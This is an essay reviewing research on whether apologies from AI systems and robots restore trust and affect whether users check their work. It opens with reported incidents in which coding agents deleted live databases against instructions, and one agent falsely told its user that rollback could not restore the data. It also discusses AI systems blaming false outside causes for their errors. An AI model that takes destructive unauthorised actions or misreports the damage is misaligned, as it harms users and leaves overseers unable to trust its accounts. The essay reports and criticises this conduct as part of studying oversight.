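In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit, which could run commands as well as write text, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted them during a "code freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote "This was a catastrophic failure on my part" and "I destroyed months of work in seconds", and admitted that it had run commands without permission.

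The agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that he could not restore the data with a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but that the rollback worked. He later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage.

People who favour prompts see this as a good example of why users should judge the facts in a message separately from its tone. The agent's admission of fault did not make its technical advice correct, although admitting to something so embarrassing may make an agent seem to be holding nothing back. The advice was easy to check. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback feature and said it covered database changes. A message such as "I deleted the database. Check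 the rollback page before you try to rebuild it" would have been more useful than the remorse.

The case does not show that the contrite wording made Lemkin believe the false claim. He might have believed a blunt error message just as readily, since the agent had carried out the deletion and seemed likely to know what it had done. He also encouraged the contrition. Goedecke writes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin pressed the agent hard, even asking it to write a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support team. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and doubts that such a quickly built project counted as "production".

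The Replit case is better evidence that an apology does not predict improvement. Gizmodo reports that on the seventh day of the trial, before the deletion, the agent called itself "lazy and deceptive" and apologised for doing what Lemkin had explicitly told it not to do. After the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving rollbacks and building a mode in which the agent could plan without changing the code. Unlike an apology, changes like these could justify restoring a user's trust, provided they work.

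Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes another case, from April 2026, in which a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, and then produced a confession. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it built safeguards. The confession could not help customers find their lost reservations.

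### The cost of constant doubt

People who favour apologies reply that constant doubt leads users to throw away good output. Shaw and Nave's results also support them. Access to a chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 14 when the chatbot was wrong. If people used a chatbot in the same way and it was right 90% of the time, they would answer about 67% of the questions correctly (0.9 × 71.0 + 0.1 × 31.5), compared with 46% without it. On these figures, even a chatbot that was right 40% of the time would be slightly better than none.

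This is a rough estimate, since people would probably use a chatbot differently if they knew how reliable it was, and a wrong answer to a puzzle does much less harm than deleting a database. But it shows how much harm a warning could do if it drove people away from a system that is usually right. De Visser and colleagues have the same worry about robots that downgrade themselves unnecessarily.

The best defence of prompts is that a clerk who checks a total can still use it if it is right, unlike one who rejects it out of doubt. This defence is less convincing when checking is slow or the message does not show where to look. A clerk who reads "This total may be wrong" but has no invoice to hand must either pay anyway or discard a total that is probably right.

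Prompts can also become as uninformative as automatic apologies. If an assistant attaches the same warning to all 100 totals, the warning does not help the clerk find the ten that are wrong. A prompt that appears mainly when a scan is blurred, or when the items do not add up to the total, directs the clerk to the invoices most likely to contain an error. To prompt selectively, the assistant must be able to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot would need the same ability before its apologies could be worth much.

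## Does an apology restore trust, or only liking?

An apology may mainly make people like a system, without restoring their trust in it. After an apology, a clerk might find the invoice assistant more pleasant and still think it bad at reading totals. Apologies would then not have the effect on trust that their supporters hope for and that people who favour verification prompts worry about. Researchers have tested this with robots that dropped eggs, misheard cards and took people to the wrong floor, and the results conflict.

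To show that an apology restored trust, researchers need ratings from before and after the mistake, to measure how far trust fell, and a comparison group that hears no apology, to measure how much trust would have come back anyway. Most of the experiments lack at least one of these. Liking may not need restoring. *A comparison of three robot recovery strategies* (Engelhardt and Hansson, 2017) reports that in the 2010 experiment in which a robot brought the wrong drink, the mistake lowered every rating of the robot except how much people liked it.

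### Liking up, judged ability down

An apology can make people like a robot more while lowering their opinion of its ability. In *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust*, Cameron, de Saille and colleagues (2021) showed 326 people one of four short videos of a small wheeled robot leading someone through a university building. The robot left the lift on the wrong floor when another passenger got out, then looked around and found that it had to go back. In one video it said nothing more. In the others it apologised, pointed out the signs that it was on the wrong floor, or did both. In every video, the robot reached the right room.

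Cameron and colleagues also describe the message about the signs as the robot saying how it would correct its mistake, so the message gave both an explanation and a plan. The table compares all participants whose video contained a message with all those whose video did not.

| Rating | Effect of the apology | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Liking (1 to 5) | Rose from 3.38 to 3.67 | Not significant |
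| Capability (1 to 5) | Fell from 3.81 to 3.56 | Rose from 3.60 to 3.78 |
| Trust in the robot's performance (1 to 7) | Fell from 5.30 to 4.96 | Not significant |
| Trust in its integrity, such as honesty (1 to 7) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Deceitfulness (1 to 7) | Not significant | Fell from 2.47 to 2.16 |
| Intention to use it (1 to 7) | Rose from 4.24 to 4.57 | Not significant |

These effects are all small. The apology raised liking by about 0.4 standard deviations and intention to use the robot by about 0.24, but it lowered ratings of the robot's capability and trust in its performance by about 0.4 each. Liking was the best predictor of whether someone intended to use the robot, and adding capability ratings did not significantly improve the prediction.

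Cameron and colleagues suggest that capability might matter more if mistakes caused real inconvenience or danger. Their participants had watched a stranger lose about a minute, and answered questions about a robot they might never meet. They may have rated the robot less capable after the apology because it confirmed that the robot was at fault, when they might otherwise have blamed the confusion at the lift. An earlier robot experiment by Kaniarasu and Steinfeld, which Cameron and colleagues cite, also found higher liking and lower judged capability.

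This combination could be good for oversight. The robot had just gone to the wrong floor, so some doubt about its navigation was reasonable. A person who keeps using a system while doubting its work has a reason to check it. However, participants saw only one trip, so there is no way to tell whether a trust level of 4.96 was more accurate than 5.30.

Engelhardt and Hansson's own experiment did not find even the gain in liking. Engelhardt, Hansson and Leite, in *Better Faulty than Sorry*, describe how 33 computer science students played a card game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao could not turn the cards over, so it asked the student to turn one and name it. Three times in each game it misheard, repeated the wrong card and asked if that was right. When the student said no, the robot did one of three things, depending on the student's group:

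- It said "OK" and moved on.
- It apologised, for example with "I'm sorry, sometimes I don't interpret speech correctly", and moved on.
- It asked the student to repeat the card, and then confirmed that it had understood.

The apologising robot scored lowest on liking, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 4.5 for each of the others. The gap was wider for perceived intelligence: the apologising robot scored 3.1, the robot that asked again 3.4 and the robot that said "OK" 3.7. Each group had only 11 students and Engelhardt and Hansson did no significance tests, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Their statement that asking again "clearly" did better than apologising is too strong.

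The researchers' explanation for the pattern is that many students repeated the card without waiting to be asked, so "OK" sounded as if the robot had now heard it correctly. Only the apologising robot seemed to carry on without correcting the mistake. An invoice assistant would give the same impression if it apologised for wrongly reporting a total of £4,310 but never gave the right one.

### Trust scores that include friendliness

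Some experiments found higher trust after an apology, but they make it hard to tell trust from liking. In *Believing in BERT* (2016), Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues had 21 people make a pretend omelette with BERT2, a humanoid robot that handed them polystyrene eggs. Each person worked with three versions of the robot. One was silent and never dropped an egg. Another was also silent, but it dropped an egg and then tried a different way of handing it over. A third dropped an egg too, but it put on an exaggerated sad face and said "I'm sorry" and "Let's try something different."

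People then rated how much they would trust each version, on a scale from 1 to 5. The talking robot averaged 2.66, significantly more than the silent, clumsy robot (2.00). The silent, reliable robot averaged 2.57, not significantly different from the talking robot. When asked which version should get a job as a kitchen assistant, 15 people chose the talking robot, although it took about 50% longer to do the task. Six chose the silent, reliable robot, and nobody chose the silent, clumsy one.

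The experiment does not show that the apology made up for the dropped egg, because the talking robot also asked before each handover whether the person was ready. One participant said its voice "stopped me wondering what was happening next". Knowing what a robot will do next is a good practical reason to trust it more, and has little to do with regret. With only 21 people, the experiment could also have missed a real difference in trust between the talking robot and the reliable one.

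At the end, the talking robot asked whether it had done well and whether it had got the job. At least nine people seemed unsure how to answer. One told the robot yes, then chose the silent, reliable version in the questionnaire. Another wrote "emotional blackmail" on his notepad. Hamacher and colleagues point out that lying to robots could have serious consequences if, for example, a robot were checking whether an elderly person had taken their medicine. A company that relies on users to report mistakes to its system could also hear about fewer of them if the system looks upset.

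In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) measured trust more often and in more detail. They asked 30 people at a university to work with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work: fetching foam blocks for a wall and counting the bricks left in storage. The robot displayed a glad face when it succeeded, and when it failed it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

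| Task | Trust after success (0 to 100) | After failure | After the apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching blocks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 |

The share of lost trust that came back is the rise after the apology divided by the fall after the failure:

fetching: (65.6 − 57.0) / (76.5 − 57.0) = 8.6 / 19.5 ≈ 44%

counting: (61.8 − 54.1) / (74.2 − 54.1) = 7.7 / 20.1 ≈ 38%

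Naderi and colleagues then grouped the items of the trust questionnaire. In the fetching task, ratings of the robot's warmth and communication fell to the mid-60s after the failure and returned to the high 70s after the apology. Ratings of its competence and consistency fell to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s. Most of the recovery therefore came from the ratings of warmth and communication.

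The questionnaire probably contributed to this result. Its 14 items cover whether the robot is friendly, pleasant, communicative and good at giving feedback, as well as reliable. A robot that has just spoken to someone about its mistake is likely to score higher on communication, even if that person has no more confidence in its next delivery. If the items were combined into a single total, the higher score would look like a recovery of trust.

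Everyone in this experiment heard the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it. After the first task, 90% of participants said they would give the robot another chance at a similar task, and 63% said so after the second, but there is no figure for a robot that failed and stayed silent. Some participants with the most negative views of robots said that on a noisy, busy building site they would value immediate action more than an apology.

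### Soldiers, civilians and beliefs about robots

Kox and colleagues compared an explanation and apology with silence in a drone experiment. They ran it with 64 civilians and again with 65 military personnel. Participants watched first-person videos of someone searching two abandoned buildings while a drone scouted ahead. On the second floor of each building, the drone reported that the way was clear, but the searcher then found either a thief, who ran off, or a smoking bomb, which did not explode. For half of the participants, the drone then attributed the error to a camera fault, with a message such as "Incorrect advice due to faulty signal from infrared camera", and added, "I am sorry this put you in danger." For the other half, it said nothing. Everyone rated their trust again after the drone's next piece of advice, before they knew whether that advice was right.

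Among civilians, average trust fell from 4.45 to 2.73 on a six-point scale. It then rose by 0.80 points if the drone had apologised and by 0.34 if it had not, a significant difference (p = 0.027). The apology added 0.46 points, or about a quarter of the fall. Kox and colleagues suggest that trust recovered without an apology because nothing else went wrong in the meantime, which participants could take as a small success.

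Trust also recovered among the military participants, but the apology made no significant difference (p = 0.174). Some of them later told the researchers that people in the military often say "I was wrong" but rarely say "I am sorry". This explanation is plausible and suggests that an assistant's wording should match how colleagues speak to each other. However, the two groups may differ less than they seem to. Kox and colleagues analysed them separately, and the apology could have had a smaller benefit in the military group, which at 65 people was too small to reveal it.

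Even among civilians, it is unclear what the apology changed. It always combined regret with an explanation, so either could have caused the effect. The trust score also combined statements such as "The drone provides good advice" and "The drone cares about my wellbeing", so an apology could have raised the score by making people feel more cared for, without changing their opinion of the advice. The explanation was also a reason for caution, because it named a faulty camera and did not mention a repair. The drone's next advice therefore deserved no more trust than before.

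Each participant also saw one drone that gave a percentage with its advice, such as "clearance detected for this environment with 70% certainty". Among civilians, trust after the mistake was 0.43 points higher for this drone than for the drone that sounded certain. This benefit is nearly as large as that of the apology, and it is better justified because people should expect some mistakes from a drone that reports 70% certainty. One mistake therefore gives them less reason to think the drone is worse than advertised.

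People also disagree about whether a robot could be sorry. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, asked 400 people how far they thought a robot could have experiences such as emotions. Each participant then worked with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot picked ten boxes, and the participant checked each box's serial number against the one on a monitor, then approved or rejected the box. In one group the robot made no mistakes. In the other four it picked the wrong box three times, and either said nothing or gave the same kind of message after each mistake.

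The table shows how strongly people's beliefs affected their reactions. When the robot apologised, for example, the change in trust after a mistake was 0.44 points more favourable for each extra point on the scale of belief in the robot's capacity for experience.

| Response to a wrong box | Effect of each extra point of belief on the change in trust |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." | +0.44 |
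| "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong." | +0.32 |
| No message | +0.15 (not significantly different from zero) |
| "I'll do better next time and get the right box." | −0.01 (not significantly different from zero) |

Belief that the robot could have experiences mattered significantly more when the robot apologized than when it stayed silent (p = 0.025). This supports the idea that an apology works by seeming sincere, which is possible only if the listener thinks the robot might have feelings. Belief that the robot could plan and act on intentions did not significantly change the effect of any message, although one might expect it to make a promise more effective.

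Esterwood and Robert conclude that the denial also worked better for people who credited the robot with experience, even though the denial was false. The evidence for this is weaker, because the effect of belief with a denial was clearly above zero but not significantly larger than with silence (p = 0.147). The researchers measured people's beliefs but did not change them, so some other difference between people could explain the results.

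If the apology result is right, designers could make apologies more effective by encouraging people to think robots have feelings. Esterwood and Robert mention friendlier behaviour as one way to do this, but warn that it may be deceptive and could lead people to trust a robot that cannot do any better. This is a more serious problem than a failed apology, because it would most affect the people with the least accurate idea of what the robot is.

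Participants in this experiment had to check every box, gaining a point for catching a wrong one and losing a point for approving one. Esterwood and Robert could have used the scores to test whether people checked less carefully after an apology, but they used them mainly as motivation and analyzed trust ratings.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Setting | Liking or warmth | Judged competence | Trust | Use or choice |
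|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron and colleagues | Video | Higher | Lower | Lower for performance | Higher intention to use |
| Engelhardt and colleagues | Live | Slightly lower, untested | Lower, untested | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hamacher and colleagues | Live | Not measured, but satisfaction was higher | Not measured | Higher | More people chose the apologising robot |
| Naderi and colleagues | Live, with no comparison group | Strong recovery | Partial recovery | 38% to 44% of the loss recovered | 90% would give it another chance after one failure |
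| Kox and colleagues | Video | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Higher for civilians only | Not measured |
| Esterwood and Robert | Interactive simulation | Not measured | Not measured | Depended on beliefs about the robot | Not analysed |

The studies conflict partly because they measured trust differently. Cameron and colleagues asked separately about trust in the robot's performance and found that the apology lowered it. Kox and colleagues combined ratings of good advice and caring into one score, and Hamacher and colleagues asked a single question about trust without specifying what the robot was being trusted to do. An apology that makes a robot seem kinder but less able could raise trust on one of these measures and lower it on another.

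The wording also matters. Nao apologized by saying that it sometimes misunderstands speech, a general weakness that gives people a fair reason to think it less intelligent. The drone's message attributed its error to a specific camera signal. The guide robot's apology made people judge it less capable and its explanation made them judge it more capable, so a message that combines the two could have little overall effect on how competent a robot seems. What the robots did instead of apologizing also varied. Silence after a dropped egg seems unresponsive, whereas Nao's "OK" sounded to some people like a correction.

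The mistakes differed in how serious they were and whether the robot corrected them. The guide robot reached the right room in every video, so viewers could forgive a short detour. After apologizing, Nao never showed that it had understood the card. The drone's mistake could have killed someone if the situation had been real.

People may react more strongly to a robot in front of them than to one in a video. At least three of Hamacher's participants seemed to copy the robot's sad expression. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not hold in a live experiment, but also suggest that the effects could be larger. These experiments can't show whether live robots have stronger effects, because the live ones had between 21 and 33 participants and the guide robot video had 326. Results vary more in small studies, so sample size could partly explain any differences between live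 robots and videos.

Cameron's experiment deserves the most weight here because it was large, varied the apology separately from the explanation, and measured warmth and competence separately. It suggests that an apology alone makes a system more likeable and slightly more attractive to use, but does not convince people that it is competent. In Naderi, perceived competence partly recovered after the apology, which is compatible with Cameron's result because some of that recovery could have happened without the apology. The civilians' response to the drone is the best evidence that an apology with an explanation can restore some trust, though this may be trust in the drone's good intentions rather than its competence.

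### Blaming something else

If an apology makes a system look less able because it admits fault, the system could blame something else instead. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026, tests this in two experiments. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, people tolerated mistakes by AI less than mistakes by humans, and a simple apology did not overcome this and could make things worse. Blaming an outside cause did more to increase reliance in objective tasks, where people expect more of AI, but a related prediction about confidence was not supported. These findings need some caution because a vendor's account is weaker evidence than the experiments themselves.

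It fits Kim and Song's finding that a machine-like agent repairs trust better when it blames something external. It seems to conflict with the shopping experiment by Mahmood and colleagues, in which people disliked assistants that blamed the engineering team. But shoppers probably saw the engineers and the assistant as part of the same company, so blaming the engineers was hardly blaming something external.

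To reduce blame and improve reliance, OwnYourAI recommends that AI systems without human-like features blame outside causes when they apologise for mistakes in objective tasks. For oversight, this is good advice only if the outside cause is real. Suppose the invoice assistant says, "I'm sorry, the scan was too blurred to read properly." If this is true, the clerk can reasonably keep their trust at 0.90 for clear scans and check blurred ones. If the scan was clear and the assistant swapped two digits, the clerk's trust should fall to 0.86, as it would after any other mistake.

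A false excuse also leads people to check the wrong places. Suppose that out of 100 invoices, 10 have wrong totals and 20 have blurred scans, and the clerk decides to check only the blurred ones. If blurring causes all the errors, the clerk will catch all 10 by opening those 20 invoices. If the assistant swaps digits equally often on clear and blurred scans, checking the same 20 will catch only about two errors, and the clerk will pay the rest of the wrong totals with more confidence than before.

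In Ashktorab and colleagues' summary of Nick Smith's requirements for an apology, the first is getting the facts right. Blaming a blurred scan meets at least that requirement if the scan caused the error. Otherwise, it gives the clerk a wrong record of what happened, which is worse than no explanation.

A company could end up wrongly blaming something else for its system's errors without intending to deceive anyone. This could happen if it tests several error messages and keeps whichever one makes people use the system most, whether or not it is true. The clerk may then ask the supplier for better scans, while nobody reports the copying fault to the people who could fix it.

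## Do people who like or trust a system check it less?

An apology that made a clerk trust the assistant too much would do little harm if the clerk still opened the invoice before paying. People who favour verification prompts doubt that the clerk would, because someone who likes or trusts the assistant has less reason to look. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign clerks to the neutral correction, the apology, the prompt or the combined message, put a wrong total in a later invoice, and record who opened the document and who found the error.

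No published experiment appears to have compared how carefully people check a system that apologises with how carefully they check one that doesn't. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulated varied whether the system apologised. Mahmood's team and Esterwood's team varied apologies in experiments where people could check the system's work, but neither reported whether an apology changed how carefully people checked. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two studies (295 and 242 people) that measured verification when people chose a medication after an AI system gave them false information. Those studies concern the false claims, not what a system says after someone notices them.

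The closest experiment in Blanchard's table is *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2024). Participants took a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot that had either a polite or a neutral tone and gave a mix of correct and false answers. The researchers used signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people tell true answers from false ones (sensitivity) and how readily they accept answers in general (response bias). For example, if ten of a chatbot's 20 answers are false, a person who rejects eight false answers and two true ones has good sensitivity. A person who rejects five of each has no sensitivity. A person who rejects nine of each also has none, but accepts answers less readily.

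Pak and colleagues conclude that politeness made people less susceptible to false answers, the opposite of what we would expect if a pleasant manner made people careless. But this may not apply to apologies, because their chatbot was polite while it answered questions, whereas an apology follows a mistake the user already knows about. The study also measured which answers people accepted, not whether they looked for a second source.

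### A chain of small effects

Without a direct test, the claim that apologies reduce checking depends on three findings from different experiments:

1. An apology makes people like a system more.
2. People who like a system more also trust it more.
3. People who trust a system more check it less.

All three could be true and the overall effect could still be tiny. To compare results from different scales, researchers often express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. Suppose an apology raises liking by 0.5 standard deviations, each standard deviation of liking raises trust by 0.6, and each standard deviation of trust lowers checking by 0.2. These numbers are invented, but the first is slightly larger than the 0.4 that Cameron and colleagues found for their guide robot. The effect of the whole chain is the product of its links:

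apology to trust: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

apology to checking: 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.06

If the tendency to check is normally distributed and 50% of clerks would open the invoice after a neutral correction, an effect of −0.06 means that about 48% would open it after an apology. A company that processes a million invoices might care about that difference, but even with a continuous measure of checking, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Esterwood and Robert's experiment, one of the larger ones on apologies, had 400 people in five groups.

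The effect could also go the other way. In Cameron's experiment, the apology lowered trust in the robot's performance by about 0.4 standard deviations. With the same last link, this apology would make people check slightly more:

(−0.4) × (−0.2) = +0.08

An apology could affect checking without changing trust. "I'm sorry, I got that wrong" reminds the clerk that the assistant makes mistakes. If this reminder raised checking by 0.1 standard deviations, it would outweigh the −0.06 from the chain. But an apology can also signal that the matter is closed, and the clerk might move on to the next invoice. The multiplication leaves out both possibilities. It also assumes that each link is causal and that all three hold for the same people doing the same kind of task.

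### Following a robot that has already got lost

Some of the evidence that people keep relying on faulty machines comes from simulated emergencies. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment by Robinette and colleagues, who had studied evacuations on screen and now tested them in a real building. They asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

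While the volunteers read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing them to an exit at the back of the building. They could have left by the marked doorway they had come in through, but all of them followed the robot, no matter how badly it had done earlier. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

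On the screen, only 24% of people followed a robot that had made a detour. The researchers suggest that the robot in the building became an authority figure for people under pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have known they were not in danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the study. Smoke in the hallway they had entered through also gave them some reason to try a different exit. The experiment therefore shows that people may follow a robot after it has failed, but not that they trusted it. It also provides no evidence about apologies, because the researchers did not compare messages about the earlier mistakes.

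A later virtual-reality study by Holbrook, Marghetis and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, is more relevant because the robot admitted its mistakes and the researchers asked how much people liked it. *За роботом хоть в огонь* ("Following a robot even into the fire"), a Russian news report in Подмосковье сегодня, gives the main results. The robot led students through a virtual building, got lost twice and admitted it before a fire or a shooting began. The researchers used a heater and the smell of smoke to make the fire more realistic.

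The study had 298 participants, and 59% of those who received dangerous instructions from the robot followed them. The figure was 69% for a humanlike robot that gestured a lot and 46% to 49% for a less humanlike one. When the robot switched itself off instead, participants looked for safety on their own. Following the robot was linked more to liking it than to thinking it intelligent. These figures are third-hand and need some caution, because the Russian report relies on a Gadget Review article about the journal paper.

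*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method, which deals with some of the problems in the Georgia Tech experiment. The robot encouraged participants to explore the first building freely and told them they could use any visible exit, so they were less likely to follow it just because they thought the study required it. Participants rated how likeable, intelligent and alive the robot seemed after the first tour, and again after it got lost twice in a second building.

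Then they heard gunshots. In the comparison group, the robot announced that it would power down. In the other two groups, it told people to hide and later tried to lead them to a distant exit near the gunman, even though they had seen others escape through closer exits. The researchers counted following this advice as overtrust.

If the published study kept this order, people rated the robot before deciding whether to follow it, so following it could not have made them like it. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to like the robot, and students who rated it highly may also have been more willing to follow instructions from anyone. If a single question poorly measured what people thought of the robot's abilities, the link with perceived intelligence may look weaker than it is. The humanlike robot's gestures could have made its directions clearer as well as making it more likeable.

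The robot also admitted its mistakes to everyone who saw it get lost. The 59% figure shows that many people still followed bad advice after the robot admitted its mistakes, but it doesn't show whether more or fewer would have done so if the robot hadn't admitted them.

People who defer to a robot when they are unsure probably don't do so mainly because they like it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in simulated images and then gave them a robot's opinion. UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) reports that about two-thirds let the robot change their minds when it disagreed. The researchers had told them that the advice could be wrong, and it was in fact random. People trusted the most humanlike robot only modestly more than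 the least humanlike one, and whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference.

Holbrook suggests another explanation in UC Merced's *How I AI*. People may stop feeling personally responsible when a robot seems to be in charge. An apology could add to this effect, because a clerk who reads "The mistake was mine" may conclude that the assistant or its maker will take responsibility for the next mistake too. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if it is true, an apology could reduce checking without changing how much the clerk trusts the assistant.

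### An engaging robot that makes mistakes

If liking a robot made people overlook its faults, an engaging robot would keep more of its influence after it starts making mistakes. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, tested something close to this with Pepper, a humanoid robot. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled. Half met an expressive version that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and made encouraging sounds. The other half met a version that followed the same script but stayed still.

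After some small talk, each man chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. He also ranked five paintings and could change his ranking after hearing Pepper's opinion. Pepper behaved well for two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

Pepper's influence on the men's choices fell by more than half once it began making mistakes. Trust fell sharply for both the expressive and the unexpressive version, so expressiveness did not protect the robot. It is less clear whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. But *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues,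 2026), written by four of the researchers, reports that mistakes reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness instead changed how people's brains responded to the mistakes.

With the expressive robot, closer coordination between two brain regions predicted higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding. Higher oxytocin predicted lower trust, which predicted less influence. This whole sequence appeared only with the expressive version, but the analysis was exploratory and each version had only about 25 participants. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that charm didn't protect the robot than that charm harmed it.

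The type of mistake may matter as well. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) cites a 2016 experiment by de Visser and colleagues in which people's trust held up better after errors when an agent was more humanlike. Pepper was rude as well as wrong, and people may expect better manners from a machine that behaves like a person. Swapping two digits on an invoice isn't rude, so a friendly invoice assistant might lose less trust for being friendly when it makes that mistake.

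Topoglu's results support the idea that reliance follows trust, since trust and reliance fell together and, with the expressive robot, lower trust predicted less influence. The results do not show that the men checked anything, because there was no correct ranking of the paintings to look up. A man who trusted Pepper less could only give its opinion less weight. Pepper also did not apologise, and Ayaz and colleagues list apologies among the things they want to test next.

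### Seeing a mind in ChatGPT

An apology suggests that a system has feelings, which might make its advice more persuasive. Colombatto and colleagues tested part of this idea with 410 US adults. Participants rated how conscious they thought ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states, ten concerning intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten concerning experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. They also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The researchers had actually taken this advice from earlier participants' answers.

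The advice disagreed with people's first answers on about 39% of the questions, and people changed their answers in 58% of these cases, or about 22% of all their answers (0.39 × 0.58). Their accuracy barely rose, from 62.7% to 63.1%. Each question had two options, so every change either corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. People must therefore have spoiled almost as many answers as they corrected, which means they were taking a lot of advice without being able to tell which of it was good.

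Researchers found that people took ChatGPT's advice more often if they thought it more intelligent, but slightly less often if they thought it more capable of experience. They suggest that people may see an emotional system as less predictable. The measure of experience included guilt, so this finding gives no reason to expect people to follow a chatbot's advice more if its apology persuades them that it feels guilty. The researchers also found that people who often used companion chatbots, such as Replika, thought ChatGPT more conscious but took less of its advice.

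The results for consciousness show what can go wrong when researchers join separate findings into a chain:

| Relationship | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Thinking ChatGPT conscious and saying one trusts it in general | 0.25 |
| Saying one trusts it in general and taking its advice | 0.41 |
| Thinking it conscious and taking its advice | −0.10 |

Someone who knew only the first two correlations might multiply them and predict a third of about +0.10. The actual figure was −0.10. It was too close to zero to establish a negative relationship, but the researchers found strong evidence against a positive one. This is not a contradiction. If *a* is the correlation between the first and second measures and *b* is the correlation between the second and third, the correlation between the first and third can lie anywhere in this range:

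*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If two of the correlations are 0.25 and 0.41, the third can be anywhere from −0.78 to 0.99, so the first two narrow it down very little. For the same reason, one study linking apologies to trust and another linking trust to checking don't show that apologies reduce checking. That requires a study that measures checking after an apology.

The study does support a link between trust and reliance. Trust in ChatGPT's advice on the population questions correlated with taking that advice at 0.58, which is strong for a questionnaire. But people answered the trust question at the end, and some may have judged their trust by remembering how often they had taken the advice. The screen also gave them nothing to compare the advice with, and trust is likely to matter more then than when a clerk can open an invoice to check the advice.

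Among the students escaping from a virtual building, liking predicted reliance better than judged intelligence did. In the population quiz, judged intelligence was the strong predictor, but that study measured whether people saw feelings in the chatbot, not whether they liked it. The quiz is more like invoice reading than the escape is, because both have a right answer and neither is an emergency. It is therefore doubtful that a clerk would accept a total mainly because the assistant was pleasant.

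### From following to checking

Following a robot shows that a person relied on it, but not whether they checked anything first. One student might follow without looking around, while another might notice an exit sign and decide that a guide robot probably knows where the gunman is. Holbrook's equipment can distinguish these two students because it records whether people see the exits, how much they look around and how long they look at the robot. The lab could use these records to test whether people who like the robot look around less, which would measure checking more directly than any of the results about following.

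Time pressure in an emergency may make people look more reliant on a system than they would be in an office. A student in a fire has seconds to decide, while a clerk can usually spare a minute to open a document. But danger also gives people a stronger reason to pay attention than office work does, which could make them more careful.

Errors are also harder to see in text. Georgia Tech's volunteers began to doubt the robot when it made obvious mistakes in front of them. But a total of £4,310 looks just as plausible as £4,130, so even an alert clerk has to open the invoice to find the mistake. Studies in which people use AI systems to read, write or answer questions are therefore better evidence about checking.

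These studies partly support the idea that confidence in a system makes people check it less. Blanchard and colleagues cite a survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. These self-reports could overstate or understate how critically people thought, and people may simply think less hard about tasks the AI does well. In Pyae's survey of chatbot users, by contrast, trusting answers and double-checking them were almost unrelated.

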